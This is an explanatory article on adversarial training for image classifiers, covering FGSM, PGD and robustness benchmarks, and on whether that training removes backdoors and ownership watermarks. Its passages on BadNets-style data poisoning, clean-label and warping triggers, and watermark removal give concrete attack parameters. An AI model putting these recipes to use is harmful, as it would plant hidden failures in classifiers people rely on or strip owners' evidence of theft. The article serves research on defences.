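# Adversarial training as a baseline defence, and whether it removes backdoors and watermarks from neural networks

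## Adversarial examples, backdoors and ownership watermarks

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs altered to make it err. Researchers developed it mainly to defend image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, against small malicious changes to those pictures. A network can also contain hidden behaviour that someone put there deliberately. An attacker may plant a backdoor, which makes a secret pattern in the input change the output, and the network's maker may plant an ownership watermark to recognise stolen copies. The network still performs normally on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal either one. Adversarial training changes much of what a network has learned, so it might plausibly remove backdoors and watermarks too, though whether it does depends on the details.

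### Adversarial examples and the training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, at test time, to make a trained model get it wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe altered pictures that a person cannot tell from the originals. Networks misclassify these pictures far more often than pictures with random noise, even when the noise is much larger, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. An attacker finds the direction from the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to take a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a set limit.

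Adversarial training turns the attack into training data. At each step the procedure makes new adversarial examples against the network as it stands at that moment, then trains on them with their correct labels. Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i)} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

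Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training pictures, $y_i$ is its label, and $\theta$ is the set of all the network's weights. The network's output on an altered picture $x_i'$ is $f_\theta(x_i')$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as that output gets further from the label. $B(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of $x_i$ that the attacker may choose from. The maximum is the highest loss among those versions, and the minimization adjusts the weights to make the sum of these highest losses as small as possible.

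Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the inner maximisation is the problem of attacking a network and the outer minimisation is the problem of training a robust one. They add that if the loss is small for every member of $B(x)$, no permitted change to $x$ can fool the network. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $B(x)$, and somebody planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that lies outside it.

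A good deal therefore hangs on how one draws $B(x)$. Usually it contains every picture within some distance ε of the original, and ε is the perturbation budget. Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 numbers move, each by at most 8 levels. (Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, hence the fractions; ε = 8 on one scale is ε = 8/255 on the other.)

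The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L2 budget of 128/255, the attacker can change one number by 128 levels and leave the rest alone, or change all of them by a little over 2. An L∞ budget would instead limit the change to each number separately. A budget is hard to interpret without the norm and the pixel scale. One can also define $B(x)$ by how far pixels may shift position instead of how much their colour values may change.

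### How a backdoor gets into a network

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares adversarial examples to bugs in an honestly made network. A backdoor, by contrast, is added deliberately, usually by poisoning the training data.

Suppose an attacker can tamper with a few of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. The attacker picks 75 at random, pastes a 3 × 3 black-and-white pattern into a corner of each and changes all their labels to "bird". The victim then trains a network in the normal way. The 75 pictures show trucks, frogs, ships and so on, and the pattern is the only thing they share that predicts the label, so the network learns to associate it with "bird". The attacker can then paste the pattern, called the trigger, onto a new picture and expect the network to return "bird", the target label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced this attack in *Label-Consistent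 Backdoor Attacks* and found that about 75 pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to make it very effective.

Gu and colleagues also backdoored a detector of American traffic signs. They trained it to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger was present, in this case a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs that carried the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, a difference unlikely to alarm a buyer. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

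Both of these are patch triggers, which overwrite a few pixels and leave the rest of the picture alone. A blended trigger spreads over the whole picture instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a second image $k$, for instance a Hello Kitty cartoon, into each picture $x$:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha \cdot k + (1-\alpha) \cdot x$$

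With a small α, the cartoon is barely visible. In the face-recognition experiments, adding 115 poisoned pictures to a collection of around 600,000 could give the attack a success rate above 80%. The attacker can also keep α small in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and raise it when using the backdoor.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a trigger that bends the picture slightly, always in the same way, and adds no foreign content. The method draws random displacements on a 4 × 4 grid, interpolates them smoothly across the image, and shifts the pixels accordingly. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network classified 94.15% of ordinary pictures correctly and assigned 99.55% of the warped ones to the target class. When Nguyen and Tran used poisoning alone, the network responded to pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they also trained it on pictures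 bent in other random ways, with correct labels. This requires control of the training process, which an attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset lacks.

Measured against a perturbation budget, these triggers differ in how many numbers they change and by how much. A 3 × 3 patch changes at most 27 of the image's 3,072 numbers, but may change some of them by 100 levels or more, far beyond an L∞ budget of 8/255. A Hello Kitty image blended in at α = 0.1 can change nearly every number, but none by more than about 25 levels. A warp's effect depends on the picture, since shifting pixels changes little in an area of clear sky and a lot along a sharp edge.

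The bird example is dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned pictures carry wrong labels. Anyone who inspects the data can easily spot a truck labelled "bird". To test this, Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to flag suspicious pictures in a training set that contained 100 poisoned ones. About 20 of the 300 most suspicious pictures were poisoned.

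Clean-label poisoning avoids this giveaway. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a study of how to find poisoned training data, explains that the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. A bird with a patch in the corner stays labelled "bird". But the network can recognise the bird without using the patch, so it is unlikely to learn to rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues found the plain version of this attack ineffective. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes.

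To fix this, they made the birds harder to recognise by perturbing each picture adversarially, using PGD against a separate network, before adding the patch. With 75 such pictures, the attack exceeded 50% success on half the classes. Adversarial examples, which adversarial training defends against, can therefore help to plant a backdoor. Later attacks work without this step. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled pictures, a fixed pattern and a perturbation budget of 10/255.

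### Ownership watermarks

Large networks are expensive to train but easy to copy, so owners want a way to show that a suspect network came from theirs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) do this with a secret set of key images. They collected 100 abstract pictures, gave each a random label (one was labelled "automobile"), and trained the network on these along with the ordinary data. The marked CIFAR-10 network gave the assigned label for all of the key images, compared with 7% for an unmarked network. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 93.81%, compared with 93.42% without the mark. To check a suspect network, the owner submits the key images and counts the matches.

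This watermark is technically a backdoor, and Adi and colleagues present it as one. But a backdoor trigger is usually one pattern that works on any picture, while the key images have nothing in common and each has its own label. Another difference is that the model's owner wants to keep the watermark.

Other schemes write a message into the weights. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) average the filters of one layer into a list of numbers and multiply that list by a secret matrix. Results of zero or above are read as 1s, and negative results as 0s. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes each result to the correct side of zero. A network with a 256-bit message embedded had a test error of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. Reading the message requires access to the weights, whereas checking key images requires only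 the network's answers.

A hospital can repair a downloaded network by removing a backdoor, but a thief may be able to use the same procedure to remove a watermark, and with it the owner's evidence of ownership. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) collects methods for attacking watermarks, including several that other researchers designed to clean backdoored networks.

Ownership watermarks are easily confused with two other things. One is a visible logo or cartoon used as a trigger, such as Hello Kitty above, which does not identify an owner. The other is a mark that developers hide in the pictures or text a generative model produces, to show where that output came from. A mark in a picture has to survive edits such as compression and cropping, while a mark in a network has to survive further training and the deletion of weights. Adversarial training changes a network's weights, not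 existing picture files, so it cannot erase marks in those files.

### What the experiments measure

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that a network gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker chose. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

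where $T$ adds the trigger. The condition leaves out pictures that belong to the target class anyway, because a bird with a patch that comes out as "bird" is no evidence of a backdoor. One needs both figures to judge a removal method. It is trivial to bring attack success down by wrecking the network.

For watermarks the corresponding figure is watermark accuracy, the share of the secret message that the owner can still read from a suspect model. With key images, this is the share for which the model returns the assigned label. Some of the message will match by chance, so the owner also needs a decision threshold, the watermark accuracy above which a model counts as a marked copy. Lukas and colleagues estimated thresholds for CIFAR-10 by trying 100 random keys on 30 unmarked networks, and set them so that an unmarked network would pass roughly one time in twenty. The thresholds were about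 15% for the key images of Adi and colleagues and 58% for the weight message of Uchida and colleagues. Both are somewhat above the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 10% for ten labels and 50% for bits. A watermark accuracy of 40% would therefore identify a copy under Adi's scheme but not under Uchida's.

Attack success rates need similar care. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, compared its own set-up with that of *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests 16 defences against 12 attacks. Both applied ordinary further training to CIFAR-10 networks with a patch backdoor. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 37% in one set-up and 1.5% in the other. A single figure from one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a method does or does not remove backdoors.

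### Before or after the backdoor exists

A defender can apply adversarial training at two stages. The first is training from scratch, where the defender controls the training but the data may include poisoned images supplied by the attacker. The second is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network that already has the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker delivers a finished network, so they set aside defences of the first kind as inapplicable.

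The min-max formula has different effects in the two settings. When a defender trains from scratch on dirty-label data, the sum includes the poisoned pictures, and the label $y_i$ of a truck with the patch is "bird". The inner maximisation looks for a small change that would stop the network from classifying the picture as "bird", and the outer minimisation trains the network to classify it as "bird" despite that change. Adversarial training is supposed to use correct labels, but the defender has only the labels in the dataset, and the attacker chose the labels for these pictures.

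In fine-tuning, the defender typically has a small set of clean images. *TARE* gives 5% of the training set as the standard size, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. This set has no wrong labels to reinforce the backdoor, but it also has no images containing the trigger, so the training acts directly on the backdoor only if the perturbations happen to activate it.

The split is slightly different for watermarks, because the thief starts from a marked network in both cases. Lukas and colleagues tested adversarial training as a way of fine-tuning the marked network. They also tested it from scratch, as a form of model extraction in which a new network learns from the marked one without inheriting its weights.

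## Kurakin's ImageNet experiment and what adversarial training achieves today

Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training mainly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). Kurakin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using Google's Inception v3 network. After training, the network could resist the kind of attack used in its training and very little else. Researchers have since explained why and found a better training procedure, but it requires much more computation and reduces accuracy much more.

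### One-step and iterative attacks

All the attacks in the experiment work within an L∞ budget ε, here on the 0–255 scale. The simplest is FGSM,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$, so it moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This would be the best possible attack within the budget if the loss were linear, but real losses curve. On ImageNet, FGSM made an ordinary network misclassify between 63% and 69% of images, depending on ε.

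FGSM uses the correct label $y$. The one-step least-likely-class method doesn't need it. It takes the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, $y_{LL}$, and alters the picture to make that class more probable:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y_{LL})\big)$$

For a photograph of a dog, $y_{LL}$ might be "airliner". The sign in front of ε is now a minus because the attacker wants to lower the loss for that label.

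An iterative attack repeats such a step many times, with a smaller step size α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x_t), y_{LL})\big)\Big)$$

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so an ε of 8 meant ten steps of one level each. The attacker recomputes the loss gradient after every step, so later steps can change direction. This iterative least-likely-class method fooled an undefended network more than 99% of the time. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM steps in the same way.

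### How the training worked

At each training step the procedure took a batch of 32 photographs and made adversarial versions of 16 of them, using the one-step least-likely-class method against the current weights. These replaced the originals. It then made one update to the weights to reduce the loss

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} \ell(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)\right)$$

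with $m = 32$ pictures, $k = 16$ of them adversarial, and a weight λ of 0.3 on each adversarial picture. The adversarial half of the batch therefore made up 4.8 parts in 20.8 of the total, or 23%. When Kurakin and colleagues made all 32 pictures adversarial, accuracy on clean pictures fell by another 1.3 points and resistance to the attack hardly changed.

Kurakin and his colleagues mixed clean and adversarial pictures within each batch because Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network according to their average and spread over the current batch. They found that each batch needed both kinds of picture for this to work well.

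They also had to vary ε, because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. They drew a new ε for each picture from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8, truncated to between 0 and 16, which makes small perturbations more common than large ones. Fifty machines, each with its own batch of 32, ran the procedure for about 150,000 steps, using only clean pictures for the first 10,000.

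### Results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested both networks on 50,000 separate photographs and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a network's first choice was the correct label. The ordinary network scored 78.4% on clean photographs and the adversarially trained one scored 77.6%. The scores on altered photographs were as follows.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
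|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step least-likely-class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

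Adversarial training worked well against one-step attacks. At ε = 8, it raised accuracy on adversarial images from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. It also protected against every other one-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried. Training on random noise of the same size gave no protection, so the network had learned something specific to adversarial directions.

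Against the iterative least-likely-class attack, the adversarially trained network scored 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% of the network without adversarial training. Against the basic iterative attack, it did slightly worse than that network. Both attacks keep to the same limit ε as the one-step attack, so every picture they produce belongs to the set $B(x)$ that the min-max objective is supposed to cover. But adversarial training estimated the maximum loss over that set with a single step, and ten small steps lead to much higher losses.

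The table shows that the one-step attack is a poor estimate of the worst case. A budget of 16 permits every change that a budget of 8 permits, so the best attack at 16 must be at least as damaging as the best attack at 8. Yet the ordinary network's accuracy under the one-step attack rises from 27.2% at 8 to 29.5% at 16. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack, it falls from 1.8% to 0.7%, as expected.

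To fix this, Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples instead, but the network did not become robust. The training also took a lot of computation and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### Why a defence can look strong against its own attack

In another run, Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on FGSM examples. It then correctly classified 76.6% of clean photographs and 88.7% of photographs altered by FGSM at ε = 8, so the attack had apparently made the photographs easier to classify.

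Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step produces a pattern simple enough for a network to recognise. During training, the network learns to infer the label from this pattern. It can do the same when tested with FGSM, because the attack uses the correct label again. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an altered picture correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. An earlier MNIST classifier turned out to have leaked 79 labels out of 10,000, too few to notice among its many errors.

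The effect disappears if the attack does not use the true label, which is why the main experiment used the least-likely class. But this means that label leaking cannot account for the 3.0%. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same ImageNet network and found another problem. Training on one-step examples only requires the loss to be low at the point where the single step lands. A network can meet this requirement by becoming robust, or by changing its loss near each picture so that the gradient no longer points anywhere dangerous. In the latter case

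$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_{\text{one-step}}), y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)$$

and the harmful pictures are still there, but one step doesn't reach them.

Several measurements support this explanation. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack could reach. On the adversarially trained network, it reached only 7%. The average cosine similarity between the directions chosen by one-step and multi-step attacks also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was larger on average than in the ordinary network, but it had become a poor indicator of which changes to the input would raise the loss most, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

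An attacker can get around this defence by computing the gradient on a different network. Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on an ordinary Inception v4 network and applied them to the adversarially trained Inception v3. The error rate was 36.3%, against 26.6% for perturbations computed on the trained network itself, so an attacker without access to the network's weights did better than one with access. Kurakin and colleagues had hoped for the reverse, because iterative examples made for one network rarely fool another. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also made the attack much stronger, since it moved the image out of the small region where the gradient is misleading.

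Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. Some of the adversarial examples come from other, already trained networks that stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. The resulting ImageNet network won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which attackers did not have access to it. Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under future attacks made without such access, provided these are not much stronger on average than the attacks used in training. The method was not meant to fully protect against an attacker who knows the weights.

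### Training on multi-step examples

Mądry and colleagues went back to the remedy that had failed on ImageNet, this time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and with high-capacity networks. Their attack, PGD, takes the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi_{B(x)}$ moves a picture that has left the permitted set back to the nearest point inside it. With an L∞ budget this is the same as the clip operation above, so PGD is the basic iterative method with one addition: it begins from a random point in $B(x)$. For CIFAR-10 they trained with a budget of 8, seven steps and a step size of 2. They trained only on the adversarial versions, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had kept half of each batch clean.

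Seven steps can close the gap that one step leaves open only if they get near the true maximum. They might not, because the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks and PGD could stop at a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took individual pictures and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in $B(x)$ would be, but at almost the same loss. The researchers conjecture that further searching with gradients is therefore unlikely to find an example with a much higher loss, and that lowering the loss at the point PGD reaches should lower it nearly everywhere in $B(x)$. They acknowledge that higher, isolated peaks might exist.

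The outer minimisation treats the worst altered picture as fixed while updating the weights, even though changing the weights changes which picture is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for a smooth loss because the gradient taken at the worst picture gives a direction that reduces the highest loss. The networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in the experiments.

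PGD also makes it harder for a network to appear robust when it isn't. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that label leaking disappeared with iterative examples, and suggested that these are too varied for a network to recognise. Gradient masking is harder too, because the gradients would have to mislead the attack at each of seven points, and the attack starts from a different random place every time.

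The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Its accuracy fell about ten points from one step to twenty, whereas the ImageNet network's had fallen from 74.5% to 3.0%. Training on FGSM examples at the same budget gave no robustness to PGD. FGSM training did better at small budgets, because the loss is nearly linear over a short distance and one step lands near where PGD would.

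Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training. A robust classifier has to classify every slightly altered version of a picture correctly, as well as the picture itself, and this takes a more complicated boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks with PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every input, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

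PGD training is slow because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as an ordinary training step does. Seven PGD steps plus the weight update therefore take roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. Practitioners use fewer steps where they can. The four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were all trained with three.

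Other researchers have gone back to training on single-step attacks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) describes the main risk as catastrophic overfitting, in which a network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. The paper's method saves memory instead of computation. Wang, Ding and Wang found that 5% of the weights in a pretrained network received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training, and that updating only such a subset made networks about as robust as updating every weight. Setting those weights to zero in a trained network cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%.

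### Current records

Researchers learned from label leaking and gradient masking not to trust a defence that only its inventors had attacked. Many now use a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two automatically tuned versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, a random search. Square Attack does not use gradients, so gradient masking does not protect against it. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly under attack.

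RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by this measure. For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they reported, so their evaluation has held up well. In April 2026 the leading entry was a very large convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers added 300 million synthetic pictures to the training data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

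A network that is not on the leaderboard has done slightly better. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. They trained a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small squares, for 10,000 epochs on a mixture of real and generated pictures.

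Much of the progress since 2017 seems to come from extra data. In a shorter series of runs with a smaller transformer, Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures. With real pictures only, the network scored 77.2% on clean inputs and 56.9% under forty-step PGD. With nine generated pictures to every real one, those scores rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on a quarter of the test pictures at this budget.

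Researchers usually test ImageNet networks at half that budget, 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a robust accuracy of 38.61% as a new record. The highest RobustBench entry in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. Its network has an added component, MeanSparse, that damps small variations in the hidden signals. The robust accuracy may be somewhat too high, because a CIFAR-10 network with the same component scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which RobustBench lowered to 73.10% after an attack adapted to the component.

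The highest ImageNet figure comes from training on a far larger scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a giant vision transformer using DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion pictures. It beat the previous L∞ record under AutoAttack, about 59.6%, by 11.4 points, which puts it at roughly 71%. Kurakin and colleagues' network scored 7.5% at the same budget against a weaker attack.

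### The cost in clean accuracy

The network in the 2016 experiment gained so little robustness that its 0.8-point loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy a more robust network would lose. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean pictures, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has the same small image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. All of the ImageNet matches are exact, and restricting CIFAR-10 to exact matches changes the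 average loss only slightly, to 7.9 points.

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data is 99.5% accurate, and the ten most robust networks average 5.9 percentage points less. The gap looks smaller on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the leading robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network at the bottom. But that ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images.

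Wang, Ding and Wang mention one explanation of the trade-off, from Ilyas and colleagues. Some patterns in pictures help to predict the label but are easily disturbed by a small perturbation. An ordinary network gains accuracy from these patterns, but a network that has to withstand perturbations cannot depend on them, so it loses part of that accuracy. More data and larger networks can reduce the loss, though Bunzel found only two robust networks that beat their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points.

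### Perturbations unlike those in training

All of these records concern an attacker who keeps to the budget and norm used in training. Some arithmetic helps to show how much this leaves out. On CIFAR-10 the usual L2 budget is 0.5, or about 128/255. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, the L2 length of the change is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

which is more than three times that budget. An L2 attacker, on the other hand, may spend the whole budget on one number and move it sixteen times as far as the L∞ budget allows. Neither set contains the other, so low loss throughout one of them guarantees nothing about the rest of the other.

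In practice the protection transfers poorly to other norms. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, cite earlier experiments in which robustness dropped sharply when the norm used in testing differed from the one used in training. They say that improving L∞ robustness typically reduces L2 robustness, so they train a separate network for each norm and repeatedly average the networks' weights to get some of both. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten networks from RobustBench's L∞ list for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies from 43% to 71%, and attacked them under L∞, L2 and L1, which limits the sum of all changes. Testing under several norms revealed failures that did not show up in the L∞ score alone.

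However, the amount of transfer depends on the network's design. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), trained networks only on L∞ perturbations and replaced the usual first step, which divides the picture into separate squares, with a short stack of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image). This change made the networks more robust to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training. A result for one design may therefore not hold for another.

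Robustness depends on the size of the perturbation as well as the norm used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbation budgets other than the one used in training. Below that budget, the networks did as well or better. Above it, the accuracy of the MNIST network, trained at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell sharply. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts to train the network with budgets up to 1.0, but none above 0.3 succeeded. A budget of 0.5 is a limit in any case, because an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any image a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the digit.

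Adversarial training makes a network resistant to perturbations like those it trains on. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still classifies about 74% of test pictures correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. One has to test separately whether it resists a change of 100 levels confined to a few pixels, or a shift in the pixels' positions.

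## Why removal methods are compared with adversarial training

Anyone who proposes a new way to remove backdoors has to compare it with an existing method, and adversarial training is an obvious choice. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when several attackers poison the same dataset. It used adversarial training as its baseline because the method is "extremely common" and people already use it against adversarial examples, backdoors and poisoning. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) cites five earlier works that used adversarial training on possibly poisoned data. There are also technical reasons to expect the method to work, but they are weaker than they first appear.

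### The case for the baseline

Many removal methods require knowledge of the trigger, but adversarial training does not. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes backdoors from language models, assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. Neural Cleanse, an older method for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network, which only works if the trigger is the same in every picture. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on WaNet and another attack whose trigger varies with the picture. It left the attack success rates unchanged at 99.50% and 99.24%.

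A trigger is also a change to the input that makes the network err, which is what the inner maximisation looks for. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write backdoor removal as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

This is almost the objective of Mądry and colleagues, except that a single change δ, of size at most $C$, has to work on all the pictures at once, as a trigger does. Ordinary adversarial training finds a separate change for each picture.

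Zeng and colleagues first tried to solve this problem by adversarial training, alternately computing one perturbation for all the pictures and training the network against it. The attack success rate varied widely across 20 runs, and it fell slowly and erratically within each run. This was partly because the standard algorithm for finding such a perturbation adds up the perturbations for individual pictures, which can cancel each other out. Their own method also accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the network's weights.

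Mu and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of the baseline. They made adversarial examples for networks with and without backdoors, aiming to cause any misclassification. In networks without a backdoor, the examples were spread evenly over the wrong classes (about 11% in each on CIFAR-10), but in networks with one, more than 40% were classified as the attacker's target class. The backdoored networks' internal activations for these examples also resembled those for images containing the trigger. Mu and colleagues suggest that the adversarial attack tends to activate the same neurons as the trigger. For a linear classifier, they prove that at least a certain share of the adversarial perturbation points in the direction of the trigger.

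If that is right, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can train on correctly labelled adversarial examples as a substitute for correctly labelled triggered pictures. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial versions of a small clean set, and then on the clean pictures. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 1.09% for a patch trigger and from 99.50% to 0.46% for WaNet, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

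### The size of a trigger

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, but triggers are often large by the same measure. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a 3 × 3 patch that changes each of its 27 values by 1 has an L2 size of √27, or about 5.2. Blending an image into a CIFAR-10 picture at 10% changes each of the picture's 3,072 values by at most 0.1, so the L2 size of the change can reach 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5.

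| | L∞ size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch, at most | 1 | 5.2 |
| Image blended at 10%, at most | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Usual training budget | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The patch can change an image by 32 times the L∞ budget, and the blended image can change it by three times that budget. Both changes can be more than ten times the L2 budget. These are upper limits. A white patch on a white corner, for example, changes nothing. An image blended in at 3% would stay within the L∞ budget, since it changes no pixel value by more than 7.65 levels.

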